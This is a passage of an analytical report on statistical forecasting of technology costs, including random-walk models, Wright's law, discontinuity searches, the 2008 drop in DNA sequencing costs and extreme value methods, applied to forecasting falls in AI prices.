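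The selection of improving technologies is harder to correct. The test left out 13 technologies whose costs did not clearly decline, including crude oil and nuclear power. The cost of nuclear power rose by about 0.13 a year in logs. A forecaster at the start of a record cannot know whether the cost will fall by the end. Some technologies that look promising after five good years will turn out like nuclear power, so a real forecaster's errors are probably larger than those in the test.

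The method gives a wide forecast range for solar modules, even though their price had fallen steadily for three decades. With 33 past changes, a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and θ = 0.63, the median forecast for 2030 is about $0.15 per watt, down from $0.82 in 2013. The 95% range runs from 2 cents, a fortyfold fall, to about $1.13, a small rise. Farmer and Lafond estimate a 5% chance that the 2030 price will be at or above its 2013 level.

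### Does it help to know how much producers will make?

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested whether Wright's law, which uses more information than Moore's law, forecasts costs better. It covered 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years and compared six rules, which related cost to time, cumulative production, cumulative production a year earlier, annual production, or two of these factors at once. For each year in each record, it fitted the rules to all earlier data and forecast the remaining costs.

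Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The rule based on annual production did worse at short horizons. One of the two-factor rules fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. The other did worse at long horizons. With records this short, an extra parameter mostly adds error. For the remaining rules, the square root of the error in log cost grew by about 2.5% per year of horizon. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

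The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If log cumulative production rises by r each year, Wright's law implies that log cost changes by ωr each year, which is Moore's law with μ = ωr. The engineer Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that the relation holds closely in their data.

Lafond and colleagues took up the comparison with a version of Wright's law that also lets shocks accumulate:

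y(t) − y(t−1) = ω × (x(t) − x(t−1)) + η(t)

Here x is the logarithm of cumulative production and η is the shock. When the hindcasts were repeated on 51 technologies, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. It did so despite a large advantage, since the forecaster was assumed to know later production in advance. The forecasts from both laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

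Their explanation is that cumulative production is very smooth, because one bad year hardly changes the total. If production grows by 10% a year, the volatility of cumulative production is only about 22% of the volatility of annual production. The logarithm of cumulative production then rises almost in a straight line over time, so a forecaster can't tell whether costs depend on time or on cumulative production. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues directly estimated a drift of −0.1213, while Wright's law implied −0.1209.

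If production suddenly grew much faster, Moore's law would predict no change in the rate at which costs fall, while Wright's law would predict a faster fall. The Wright's law forecast would also become less certain, because any error in ω is multiplied by more growth. If experience grows twice as fast as it did in the past, that part of the expected squared error is four times as large. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which law would be right.

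The correlation between production and cost does not prove that production lowers costs, because lower prices also increase demand, which raises production. In a real forecast, forecasters must also predict production. They often use an S-curve, in which growth is exponential at first and slows as the market fills up, but *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) finds biases in the standard ways of fitting one.

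Forecasting AI costs this way also requires deciding what counts as production, which could be tokens sold, models trained or chips made, and whether one company's experience helps its rivals. In *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers (machines that split water to make hydrogen), different but defensible assumptions about which experience counts led to materially different cost forecasts, even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling of experience.

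Farmer and Lafond expected that forecasts using data on production, patents and research spending would eventually outperform the simple random walk. Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) surveys a decade of time-series work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. Its topics include patent networks and the spread of new technologies. The random walk is still the benchmark with the most extensive published tests.

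### Trends against models and experts

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) applied the method of Lafond and colleagues to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers. At regular intervals in each record, they fitted Wright's law to the data up to that point and forecast later costs with a 95% range, using the actual later production. Most of the later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within the ranges. The forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate, but their ranges were already wide because the record was short and volatile.

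"Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition" compares actual solar costs with 2,905 projections from nine teams that build large models of energy and the climate. On average, the projections were for the cost of solar systems to fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none were for a fall of as much as 6% a year. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade, compared with 23% in the average projection.

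Was this a shock? Compared with the average projection, it was a large one, about −1.4 in logs. Compared with the random walk, it was nothing unusual. Farmer and Lafond's drift of −0.10 for solar modules implies a log change of −1.0 over ten years, and the actual change was about −1.6. With their volatility and correlation, the difference is less than one standard deviation of the forecast error. (System costs include more than modules, so the comparison is approximate.)

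Some of the surprise came from the modelling teams' own assumptions. Many of their models contain a floor, a cost below which solar power can never fall, and actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors and do not use them. Modellers call these results projections because they do not intend them as forecasts. But *Clean technology cost projections*, published in 2025, notes that many of the figures energy planners rely on are still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries.

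*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared the two laws with expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of future costs. For six energy technologies, it checked both kinds of forecast against actual costs in 2019, using model forecasts made from data available in various past years. The models' ranges contained the actual cost more often, and their medians were closer to it. In forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Since the experts' earlier ranges had missed more often, this looks like overconfidence.

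Yet every method underestimated progress for almost all of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, as new policies and market forces sped up progress in many technologies at once. A random walk can't predict such a change. It also treats the technologies as independent, so it would greatly underestimate the chance of all of them beating their forecasts together. AI developers use similar chips and copy each other's methods, so shocks to their costs are probably correlated too.

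Costs in this study fell more than forecast, whereas Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts overestimated the decline. Adding a fixed correction for optimism or pessimism to a new forecast would therefore be a mistake.

Experts may be more useful for a technology with hardly any cost record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts assess how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each customer, and researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for similar technologies. For solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs.

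### Faster technologies are more volatile

None of these studies tested anything that became cheaper as quickly as AI. But Farmer and Lafond found a pattern that might help with the extrapolation. Across the 53 technologies, those with a steeper drift also had larger shocks. They fitted the relation in two ways:

linear: K = 0.02 − 0.76μ (R² = 0.87)

log-log: K = e^(−0.68) × (−μ)^0.72 (R² = 0.73)

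Farmer and Lafond had no reason to expect in advance that technologies that improve faster would also fluctuate more. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return in technology, as they do in finance, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

Some of the relation follows from the random walk itself. If a technology went through the same history c times as fast, its yearly drift and variance would both be c times as large, so its volatility would be √c times as large. Speed alone would therefore give an exponent of 0.5 in the log-log fit. The estimated exponent is 0.72 with a standard error of 0.06, so fast technologies seem to be more volatile than their speed can explain.

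There is little evidence for this among fast-improving technologies. In 48 of the 53 technologies, the drift lies between −0.01 and −0.12. Only laser diodes, computer memory, transistors, hard disks and DNA sequencing improved faster, and these five largely determine the slope of the linear fit. DNA sequencing, the technology closest to AI, improved fastest, with a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83. At that drift, the linear fit gives a volatility of 0.66 and the log-log fit gives 0.45, both of which are too low.

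### A one-year range for AI prices

Suppose that the price of running a model at a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, a drift of −2.30. Suppose also that the forecaster has five past changes and that shocks are uncorrelated. For a forecast one year ahead, τ + τ²/m is 1.2. The 95% range of a t distribution with four degrees of freedom extends 2.776 units to either side. With the linear fit,

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × 2.30 = 1.77

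range = −2.30 ± 2.776 × 1.77 × √1.2 = −2.30 ± 5.38

The log change therefore lies between −7.69 and +3.08, from a 2,200-fold fall to a 22-fold rise. The table repeats the calculation with the log-log fit and with a third guess, in which AI costs behave like solar module costs sped up 23 times. It also includes solar modules at their actual speed for comparison.

| Source of the volatility | Drift | K | 95% range after one year |
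|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit | −2.30 | 1.77 | 2,200-fold fall to 22-fold rise |
| Log-log fit | −2.30 | 0.92 | 166-fold fall to 1.7-fold rise |
| Solar modules, sped up 23 times | −2.30 | 0.72 | 89-fold fall to 1.1-fold fall |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 1.7-fold fall to 1.4-fold rise |

The fits in the first two rows use the same data. Both give a volatility of about 0.10 for costs that fall as fast as those of solar modules, so data on ordinary technologies can't show which fit is right. If costs fall tenfold a year, a drift almost three times that of the fastest technology in the data, one fit gives nearly twice the volatility of the other. The linear fit's higher R² doesn't show that it is better either, because the two fits measure their errors on different scales.

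The ranges are also wide because the calculation treats K as an estimate from only five changes. If a forecaster knew that K was exactly 1.77, the normal distribution would apply and the range would shrink to between a 450-fold fall and a 4.5-fold rise. If K were exactly 0.92, the range would run from a 73-fold fall to a 1.4-fold fall. But nobody knows K exactly, and most AI price series contain fewer than five yearly changes. Allowing for correlated shocks would make little difference, since correlation mainly affects forecasts over several years.

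A range from a 2,200-fold fall to a 22-fold rise is almost useless for planning. It would include every yearly rate that researchers have measured for AI prices, from Zhu's 7% to Epoch AI's 900-fold. The log-log range is narrow enough that measured prices could contradict it, and a 900-fold yearly fall would be a rare event under that forecast.

The lowest price so far at a fixed capability cannot rise, but the random walk with the linear fit gives a 15% chance that it will be higher after a year, and the log-log fit gives a 4% chance. Farmer and Lafond's records mostly contain yearly unit costs, which can rise or fall. Their model is better suited to a series such as the average price that buyers pay than to the lowest price so far. Forecasting the lowest price would require modeling the timing and size of the drops.

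The method is better supported for the cost of computation. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip costs fall 33% a year, and the equivalent drift of −0.40 is within the range of the technologies in the test. Volatility is 0.32 with the linear fit and 0.26 with the log-log fit. With five past changes, the 95% range for the next year runs from a fourfold fall to a 1.8-fold rise with the linear fit, and from a 3.3-fold fall to a 1.5-fold rise with the log-log fit. Someone deciding whether to finance a data centre could use either range, and in both, chip costs might well rise.

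## Does the historical record contain fat-tailed surprises?

Farmer and Lafond looked for fat tails in the errors of their cost forecasts and found little sign of them. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for jumps and found ten, each worth more than a century of earlier progress (*Discontinuous progress investigation*, 2015). The two groups measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Neither result rules out rare and very large falls in cost.

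### What the test on 53 technologies could detect

Farmer and Lafond's real forecast errors were about twice as large as the basic random walk predicted. They tested indirectly whether fat tails could explain the difference, by simulating random walks whose yearly shocks came from Student's t distribution with three or seven degrees of freedom. They made their usual forecasts from the simulated costs, divided each error by the volatility estimated from recent changes, and recorded how the average squared error grew with the forecast horizon.

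Fat-tailed shocks increased the simulated errors mostly at short horizons, so they could not explain the basic model's errors at long horizons. Correlation between one year's shock and the next increased the simulated errors at medium and long horizons. Farmer and Lafond concluded that fat tails are not the main reason the basic model falls short.

Dividing the forecast errors by estimated volatility probably causes this pattern. Five yearly changes seldom include an extreme shock, so the volatility estimate is usually too low, and an extreme shock in the next year looks very large by comparison. Over long horizons, most of the error comes from misestimating the drift. If a jump among the five changes distorts the drift estimate, it also raises the estimated volatility, which cancels much of the jump's effect on the scaled error.

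The test shows that fat tails can't explain the long-range errors, but it doesn't show that shocks are normally distributed. One and two years ahead, where fat tails would matter most, the real errors were visibly larger than even the correlated model predicted. The one-year figure was at the edge of the range consistent with the simulations.

Moderately fat tails would also be hard to detect with this test, because the scaled errors have fat tails even when every shock is normal. The record lengths in Farmer and Lafond's table allow only 684 one-year forecasts, a small sample for studying events that might happen once in a thousand years.

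### Ten jumps worth a century each

AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. In its example, a quantity stands at 600 and grows by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump counts as 95 years. The group recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of a century or more large. It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend, judged by eye, was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

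The search covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large, and traced them to 63 events. Ten of these events produced a jump that was both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

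None of the ten jumps is in a cost. They are in height, size, speed, altitude, length, temperature and the energy released per weight of explosive. AI Impacts did look at some costs, but found no clear jump in any of them:

| Invention | Measure of cost | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Real price of books | Sharp fall, but the earlier trend is too unclear to call it a jump |
| Whitney's cotton gin | Cost per value of cotton ginned | Probably no large jump, possibly a moderate one |
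| Penicillin | Full cost of treating syphilis | No large jump seen in a brief check |
| Nuclear weapons | Cost-effectiveness of explosives | No clear progress, on weak evidence |

Whether nuclear weapons were a sudden jump depends on the measure. They were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, but may not have improved energy per dollar at all. Similarly, a new AI model can score far higher than earlier ones but cost so much to run that the price of a given result hardly changes.

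Jumps were most common in measures that capture only one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends measured something closer to a product's whole purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could gin in a day, and averaged 0.3 jumps each, with no large ones. A builder who wants the biggest ship in the world can sacrifice profit to get it, as the owners of the Great Eastern did. Trade-offs that suddenly improve cost are harder to find, because cost already includes most of what the builder would sacrifice.

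The size of some jumps also depends on how the analyst extends the trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically. A hyperbola fits the earlier data on British warships well.

Gradual progress can cause a sudden jump when it crosses a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic because no aircraft had the range. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, raised that record about fourfold. Similarly, the lowest price for GPT-4o's score fell 18-fold in one day, when a model from a cheap tier first matched that score.

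### Years of progress and the size of a shock

Measuring jumps in years of progress lets us compare bridges with superconductors. But it is a poor guide to the size of a cost shock, because ten years of progress is a much larger change in a fast trend than in a slow one. The table converts a ten-year jump into log changes, using Farmer and Lafond's drifts for the first three rows.

| Trend | Drift per year | Log change in a ten-year jump | Unexpected fall in cost |
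|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, United States | −0.02 | −0.2 | 18% |
| Median of the 53 technologies | −0.07 | −0.7 | 50% |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | −1.0 | 63% |
| DNA sequencing, 2002 to 2007 | −0.43 | −4.3 | 74-fold |
| AI prices at a thirteenfold yearly fall | −2.6 | −26 | 140 billion-fold |

By this measure, AI prices will almost never jump. DeepSeek-R1's price was the largest shock among the five well-known price drops examined earlier, at −2.4, but it amounted to less than one year of progress at the thirteenfold rate, so it would not be counted in a search like AI Impacts'. A finding that large discontinuities are rare would therefore offer little reassurance to a data centre owner, who can lose money from a jump equal to nine months of progress.

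### Why the jumps give no yearly rate

AI Impacts calculated several rates of jumps, but they differ widely and are hard to treat as probabilities. The average trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years. Pooling the years of all the measures gives a rate of only about 0.02% a year, but those years include thousands of early ones with poor data. Large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points, but a data point might cover a year in one trend and a century in another.

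The way the group chose its trends is a bigger obstacle. It began with inventions that people had suggested as sudden breakthroughs, then looked for measures that might show them. The group describes the resulting frequency as a loose upper bound for similar trends. But it may also have missed jumps, because some of its records cover only a few years. The 14 large, robust jumps come from ten events, because one event can affect several related measures. The 1919 flight, for example, set one record for carrying passengers and another for carrying weapons.

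*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which AI Impacts wrote before completing its investigation, called the base rate of large jumps extremely low. AI Impacts had by then verified about five jumps of more than ten years. Its later count is much higher, partly because it searched more systematically.

That page also excluded cases in which a quantity rises from zero for the first time. This matters for AI prices because the price of a given capability is undefined until some model reaches it. Buyers can then suddenly purchase something that was unavailable at any price, but neither a price series nor a search for jumps in existing trends would record this as a fall in cost.

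Only two of the areas studied concern AI, and neither trend measures cost. Between 1984 and 2018, chess programs never made more than ten years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in a single jump. Image recognition didn't either when the neural network AlexNet won a major contest in 2012, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

### The cost of sequencing a genome

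The largest one-year fall in Farmer and Lafond's data is in the cost of sequencing a human genome, which means reading a person's full set of DNA. This fall is the nearest precedent for a sudden fall in AI costs, because the cost of sequencing, like the cost of computation, depends on how much data a machine can process per dollar. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost at the centres it funds. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, is the source of the figures below, which are for September in 2001 and 2002 and October in later years, and are not adjusted for inflation.

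The last column gives the forecast errors from Farmer and Lafond's method for these figures. The method forecasts each year's cost from the five previous changes and divides the error by the estimated volatility times √1.2, as in the previous section. A negative error means the cost was lower than forecast.

| Year | Cost per genome | Log change | Scaled forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $95,263,072 | | |
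| 2002 | $61,448,422 | −0.44 | |
| 2003 | $40,157,554 | −0.43 | |
| 2004 | $18,519,312 | −0.77 | |
| 2005 | $13,801,124 | −0.29 | |
| 2006 | $10,474,556 | −0.28 | |
| 2007 | $7,147,571 | −0.38 | +0.3 |
| 2008 | $342,502 | −3.04 | −11.8 |
| 2009 | $70,333 | −1.58 | −0.5 |
| 2010 | $29,092 | −0.88 | +0.2 |
| 2011 | $7,743 | −1.32 | −0.1 |
| 2012 | $6,618 | −0.16 | +1.2 |
| 2013 | $5,096 | −0.26 | +1.0 |
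| 2014 | $5,731 | +0.12 | +1.4 |
| 2015 | $1,245 | −1.53 | −1.6 |

In the year to October 2008, the cost fell 21-fold. A forecaster with data on five past changes would have expected it to fall by about a third. If those five changes had shown the true volatility, an error this large would be practically impossible under a normal distribution. The t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows for uncertainty about the volatility, gives it a probability of about 1 in 7,000.

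That is still small, but Farmer and Lafond could make 684 one-year forecasts. Even if all shocks were normally distributed, the chance of at least one fall this far below forecast would be roughly one in ten. The 2008 error also has little effect on their main statistic, because pooling technologies can leave a test almost unchanged by even the most important event in one technology's cost history. The error adds about 0.24 to the average squared error one year ahead, which is 2.4 under the basic model.

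Scaling errors by estimated volatility can also hide later surprises. Sequencing costs fell almost fivefold in the year after the 2008 fall, but the scaled error is only −0.5 because the 2008 fall had raised the estimated volatility from 0.20 to 1.18. Farmer and Lafond put the volatility of sequencing costs over the whole period to 2013 at 0.83. Without the 2008 change, it is 0.47. There are too few years of data to tell whether sequencing is a very volatile technology or a moderately volatile one that had a single jump.

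In the quarterly data, the fall looks more like a temporary break in the drift, from −0.43 a year to about −2.2, than the jump that appears in the yearly data. The cost fell 2.3-fold between October 2007 and January 2008, then 2.3-fold, 1.8-fold and 2.2-fold in the next three quarters. It then fell by about a third every quarter until April 2010, when it was 227 times lower than in October 2007. It never fell more than 2.4-fold in a single quarter during that period.

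The cause was second-generation sequencing machines, which NHGRI says replaced the established method, Sanger sequencing, at its centres in January 2008. But what the figures measure also changed. The older figures are based on reading each part of the genome about six times to assemble it. The newer machines produce shorter pieces, so the later figures are based on 10 or 30 readings, depending on the machine. They are also based on arranging the pieces with the help of an existing reference genome, which makes the job easier.

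These changes affect the size of the shock. In October 2007, reading a genome of 3 billion letters six times over cost about $397 per million letters read. If all the machines of October 2008 had to read the genome 30 times over, the cost per million letters had fallen to about $3.80, roughly a hundredfold drop in a year. The cost per genome fell only 21-fold because, on that assumption, each genome required five times as much reading.

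Costs fell much more slowly after 2011. Grant reported in *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* that sequencing became more expensive between April and October 2012, and in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's figures the cost per genome rose by 12%. A central forecast based on the five changes up to October 2011 would have put the cost of a genome at about $100 three years later. The actual cost was $5,731, 56 times the forecast. The 95% range would have included that price, but only because the 2008 fall had made the range so wide.

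The 2008 fall in DNA sequencing costs was the largest yearly cost shock in Farmer and Lafond's data. But it put costs only about six years ahead of the earlier trend, too little to count as even a moderate jump on AI Impacts' scale, because sequencing had already been getting cheaper quickly.

### Why both findings can be right

A forecaster who knows a technology's volatility faces much thinner tails than one who does not. Farmer and Lafond divide each error by the technology's volatility, so a 10% surprise in the cost of milk can count as much as a tenfold surprise in the cost of DNA sequencing. This is the right way to test their model, but it removes the differences between technologies, which are large. The volatilities range from 0.02 to 0.83, and half are 0.07 or less.

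Even if each of the 53 technologies had normally distributed shocks, a mixture of one unscaled shock from each would have an expected kurtosis of about 45, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Without DNA sequencing, it would still be about 16. The mixture has fat tails because most of the technologies have low volatility and a few have very high volatility. Someone forecasting a new technology doesn't know how volatile it is, so the mixture is closer to their actual risk than the scaled errors are. AI price series are so short that people forecasting them are nearly in this position.

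Yearly averaging can also make a jump in cost look smaller, and many of Farmer and Lafond's figures are yearly averages. If a cost falls tenfold on 1 July and is otherwise constant, the yearly averages show log changes of −0.60 and −1.70 instead of a single change of −2.30. Two large falls in a row also look like correlated shocks. Some of the correlation that Farmer and Lafond found could therefore come from jumps that averaging spread over two years, although this would not explain the sequencing data, for which they used one month per year.

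Another reason is that most cost records follow a single product, but the largest falls often come from replacing one product with another. NHGRI tracked the cost of sequencing a genome, whichever machine was used. A record of the cost of Sanger sequencing alone would not contain the 2008 fall. Farmer and Lafond's data include neoprene rubber and black-and-white televisions, and those records would also omit any sudden saving from switching to a substitute. Price at fixed capability tracks a service, whichever model provides it, so it should contain more jumps than a typical product record.

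The records also over-represent technologies that lasted, because those that failed early seldom have a long series of cost data. This probably makes unexpectedly high costs look rarer than they are, as does Farmer and Lafond's removal of technologies that did not clearly improve. The effect on sudden falls is less obvious, because a technology that became much cheaper was more likely to survive and enter the data.

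The 53 cost records contain 949 yearly changes. At AI Impacts' average rate of one large, robust jump per thousand years, they should contain about one, so finding none would mean little. But the records contain nothing even close to such a jump. In a technology with the median drift of −0.07, a jump equal to a century of progress would be a log change of −7, a fall of more than a thousandfold. AI Impacts' rate is for measures chosen because they might contain jumps, so applying it to costs without adjustment would be a mistake.

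Only one of the 53 technologies in the cost record had an unexpected cost drop of more than tenfold in one year, and it was the one whose pace was closest to that of AI.

### What step sizes should we expect?

We might learn more about large steps from a theory of how costs fall than from these few examples. The simplest such theory is Muth's, from 1986. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes it as a random search by workers on the shop floor for better techniques. They keep a new technique if it is cheaper than the current one, so the cost at any time is the lowest of all the random draws so far. Price at fixed capability is also a running minimum.

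McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, explain the mathematics for draws that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, the next draw has a probability c of being lower. When it is lower, it is c/2 on average. The expected change per attempt is therefore

−(c/2) × c = −c²/2

Improvements become rarer as the cost falls. The average cost after t attempts is exactly 1/(1+t), which is roughly inversely proportional to the number of attempts. If the number of attempts is proportional to cumulative production, this is Wright's law with a 50% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production.

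The average cost falls smoothly, but the cost of any one technology falls in steps. A successful attempt is equally likely to bring the cost to any point between zero and its current level, so half of all improvements at least halve the cost, one in ten cuts it at least tenfold, and one in a hundred cuts it at least a hundredfold. These proportions stay the same as the technology matures, but improvements become rarer, because the hundredth attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

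In Muth's model, the steps in log cost follow an exponential distribution, which has a fatter tail than a normal distribution but a thinner one than Student's t. After a very large step, the new cost is hard to beat, so the next improvement usually takes a long time. Costs in this model therefore tend to return to the average curve, whereas in Farmer and Lafond's random walk an unusually large fall in one year has no effect on later progress. Sequencing costs stagnated after their large fall, as Muth's model would predict, but one technology is too little evidence to choose between the two models.

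McNerney and colleagues extended the idea to technologies with many linked parts. Each attempt picks a part at random and draws new costs for that part and the others that depend on it, d parts in total. The new costs are kept only if their sum is lower than before. The number γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. In the simplest version, where every part has the same number of links, the total cost eventually falls as the number of attempts raised to the power −1/(γd).

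More links make progress slower because several draws have to turn out well together. They also make large steps rarer. When costs are already low, an improvement cuts the combined cost of the linked parts by a factor of x or more with probability 1/x^(γd):

| γd | Fall in total cost per doubling of attempts | Improvements that at least halve the linked parts' cost | Improvements that cut it at least tenfold |
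|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 29% | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 21% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,000 |

The last row corresponds to a cost decline of about 20% per doubling, which is typical of real technologies. Such technologies should rarely have very large steps, and the effect on the total cost is usually smaller still. If the linked parts make up a tenth of the total cost, replacing them all for free would save only 10%.

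The exception is a bottleneck. When some parts have more links than others, the parts that are hardest to improve eventually account for most of the cost. In one of McNerney and colleagues' simulations, four parts were equally slow to improve, and the total cost fell fairly steadily because the reductions from each part averaged out. In another, one part was much slower to improve than the rest, so the cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply whenever that part finally improved. Two technologies can therefore differ greatly in how suddenly their costs fall because their parts are linked differently.

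These models leave out new science. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* criticises them for ignoring the exchange between science and technology, and in Muth's model, workers always search the same fixed set of possibilities. Nuclear fission added possibilities that tinkering with chemical explosives could never have found. Random-search models may therefore underestimate the largest steps.

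AI costs also combine differently from those in McNerney and colleagues' model, where the costs of the parts add up and a small part can never produce a large saving. The factors in the introduction's cost identities multiply, so a tenfold improvement in any one makes the whole task ten times cheaper. But each factor has many parts, and most changes to those parts have brought small gains.

The NanoGPT contest offers a rough check on the predicted sizes of improvements. If the logs of 20 improvements are exponentially distributed, the three largest should make up 41% of the total in logs, on average. In the contest, the three largest of the first 20 made up 40%, which is close to the prediction. However, the participants were not searching at random, and other distributions would fit 20 improvements about as well.

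Extending that distribution to much larger steps would still be unwise. Under it, given the contest's average improvement, any one step would have about a 1 in 20 million chance of being tenfold or more. Yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers brought a 77-fold gain at 2017 training budgets.

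## Can the chance of a very large drop be estimated?

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, deals with events larger than almost anything in the record, such as the worst flood in a thousand years. Its methods use only the largest observations, because large shocks may follow a different pattern from small ones. These methods need hundreds or thousands of observations to work well, but most AI price series contain only three or four yearly changes.

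### The tail index

In many fat-tailed distributions, the probability of a shock larger than x falls as a power of x once x is large:

P(X > x) ≈ C × x^(−α)

Here X is the size of the log shock and C is a constant. The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. With an index of 3, shocks of twice the size are 2³ = 8 times rarer. For Student's t distribution, the index equals the degrees of freedom, as *Estimation of the shape parameter of a generalized Pareto distribution* (2012) notes. A normal distribution has no finite index because its tail falls faster than any power law.

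The tail index depends on whether it describes the log change in cost or the factor by which the cost falls. In Muth's model of random search, the factor has a tail index of 1, while the log changes follow an exponential distribution, which has no finite tail index. A power law in the log changes is therefore a much stronger claim than a power law in the factor.

The usual way to estimate α is the Hill estimator. Rank the observations from largest to smallest, X₁, X₂ and so on, and keep the k largest. Then

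1/α̂ = (1/k) × [ln(X₁/X₍k+1₎) + ln(X₂/X₍k+1₎) + … + ln(X₍k₎/X₍k+1₎)]

This is the average distance, in logs, between the k largest values and the first value left out. If the tail follows a power law, the standard error is about α̂/√k, which is 14% of the estimate with 50 values and 41% with six.

A second formula, due to Weissman, turns the estimate into a forecast. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) gives it for the value that an observation exceeds with probability p, when the whole sample has n observations:

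value = X₍k+1₎ × (k/(pn))^(1/α̂)

The cost of sequencing a genome shows how the two formulas behave on a short record. It has 14 yearly changes between 2001 and 2015, and 13 of them are falls. The table applies the formulas to the largest of these. (A proper analysis would subtract the expected fall first.)

| Number of falls used (k) | Estimated tail index | Fall exceeded in one year out of 100 |
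|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 73-fold |
| 4 | 1.4 | 8,000-fold |
| 5 | 1.5 | 8,000-fold |
| 6 | 0.9 | over 10 trillion-fold |

The record does not show which row is right. Using too few values makes the estimate noisy, and using too many brings in ordinary changes that don't belong to the tail. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) describes choosing the number of values, k, as a major bottleneck in applying extreme value theory. According to *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017), the Hill estimator is certain to approach the true index only if k grows without limit while shrinking as a share of the sample. Fourteen observations are far too few to rely on that result.

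Even large samples can give misleading estimates. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* simulated samples of 10,000 from distributions with a true tail index a little below 2. The Hill estimator put the index too high, which makes extreme events look rarer than they are. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) warns that the bias can remain however large the sample is, and calls the estimator dangerous for tails that only approximately follow a power law.

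### Fitting the values above a threshold

The main alternative does not assume a fat tail in advance. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which observations exceed a threshold u. For an observation above u, the probability that it exceeds u by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with index 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, the distribution ends at u + σ/|ξ|, and larger shocks are impossible. A good estimate of ξ would therefore settle whether log shocks have a fat tail, a thin one or a limit.

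*Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* recommends at least about 20 observations above the threshold, regardless of sample size. The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of observations above the threshold. With 20 such observations and an estimate of 1/3, the 95% interval runs from −0.25 to 0.92. That range is too wide to tell whether shocks have a maximum size or a tail so fat that their volatility is infinite. With the same estimate, ruling out an exponential tail (ξ = 0) would take about 60 observations above the threshold.

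*Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011) points out that in almost all cases, no threshold exists above which the generalised Pareto distribution is exactly right. Raising the threshold usually improves the approximation but leaves less data.

### When other distributions pass for power laws

In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested how much data it takes to recognise a power law. They drew samples from a power law, a log-normal distribution (in which the logarithm of the variable is normally distributed) and an exponential distribution. Samples of 100 from all three looked roughly straight on a plot with logarithmic scales, which many researchers take as the sign of a power law. A formal test on samples of that size also did not reject the power law for any of the three.

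A suggested minimum for estimating the exponent is 50 tail observations. Researchers may need about 1,000 if they must also find where the tail begins, although that number comes from a deliberately difficult test. The table converts these rules of thumb into years, assuming that the tail is the largest tenth of yearly changes.

| Task | Tail observations | Years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a generalised Pareto distribution | 20 | 200 |
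| Estimate a power-law exponent | 50 | 500 |
| Tell a power law from a log-normal or exponential | more than 100 | more than 1,000 |
| Find where the tail begins | 1,000 | 10,000 |

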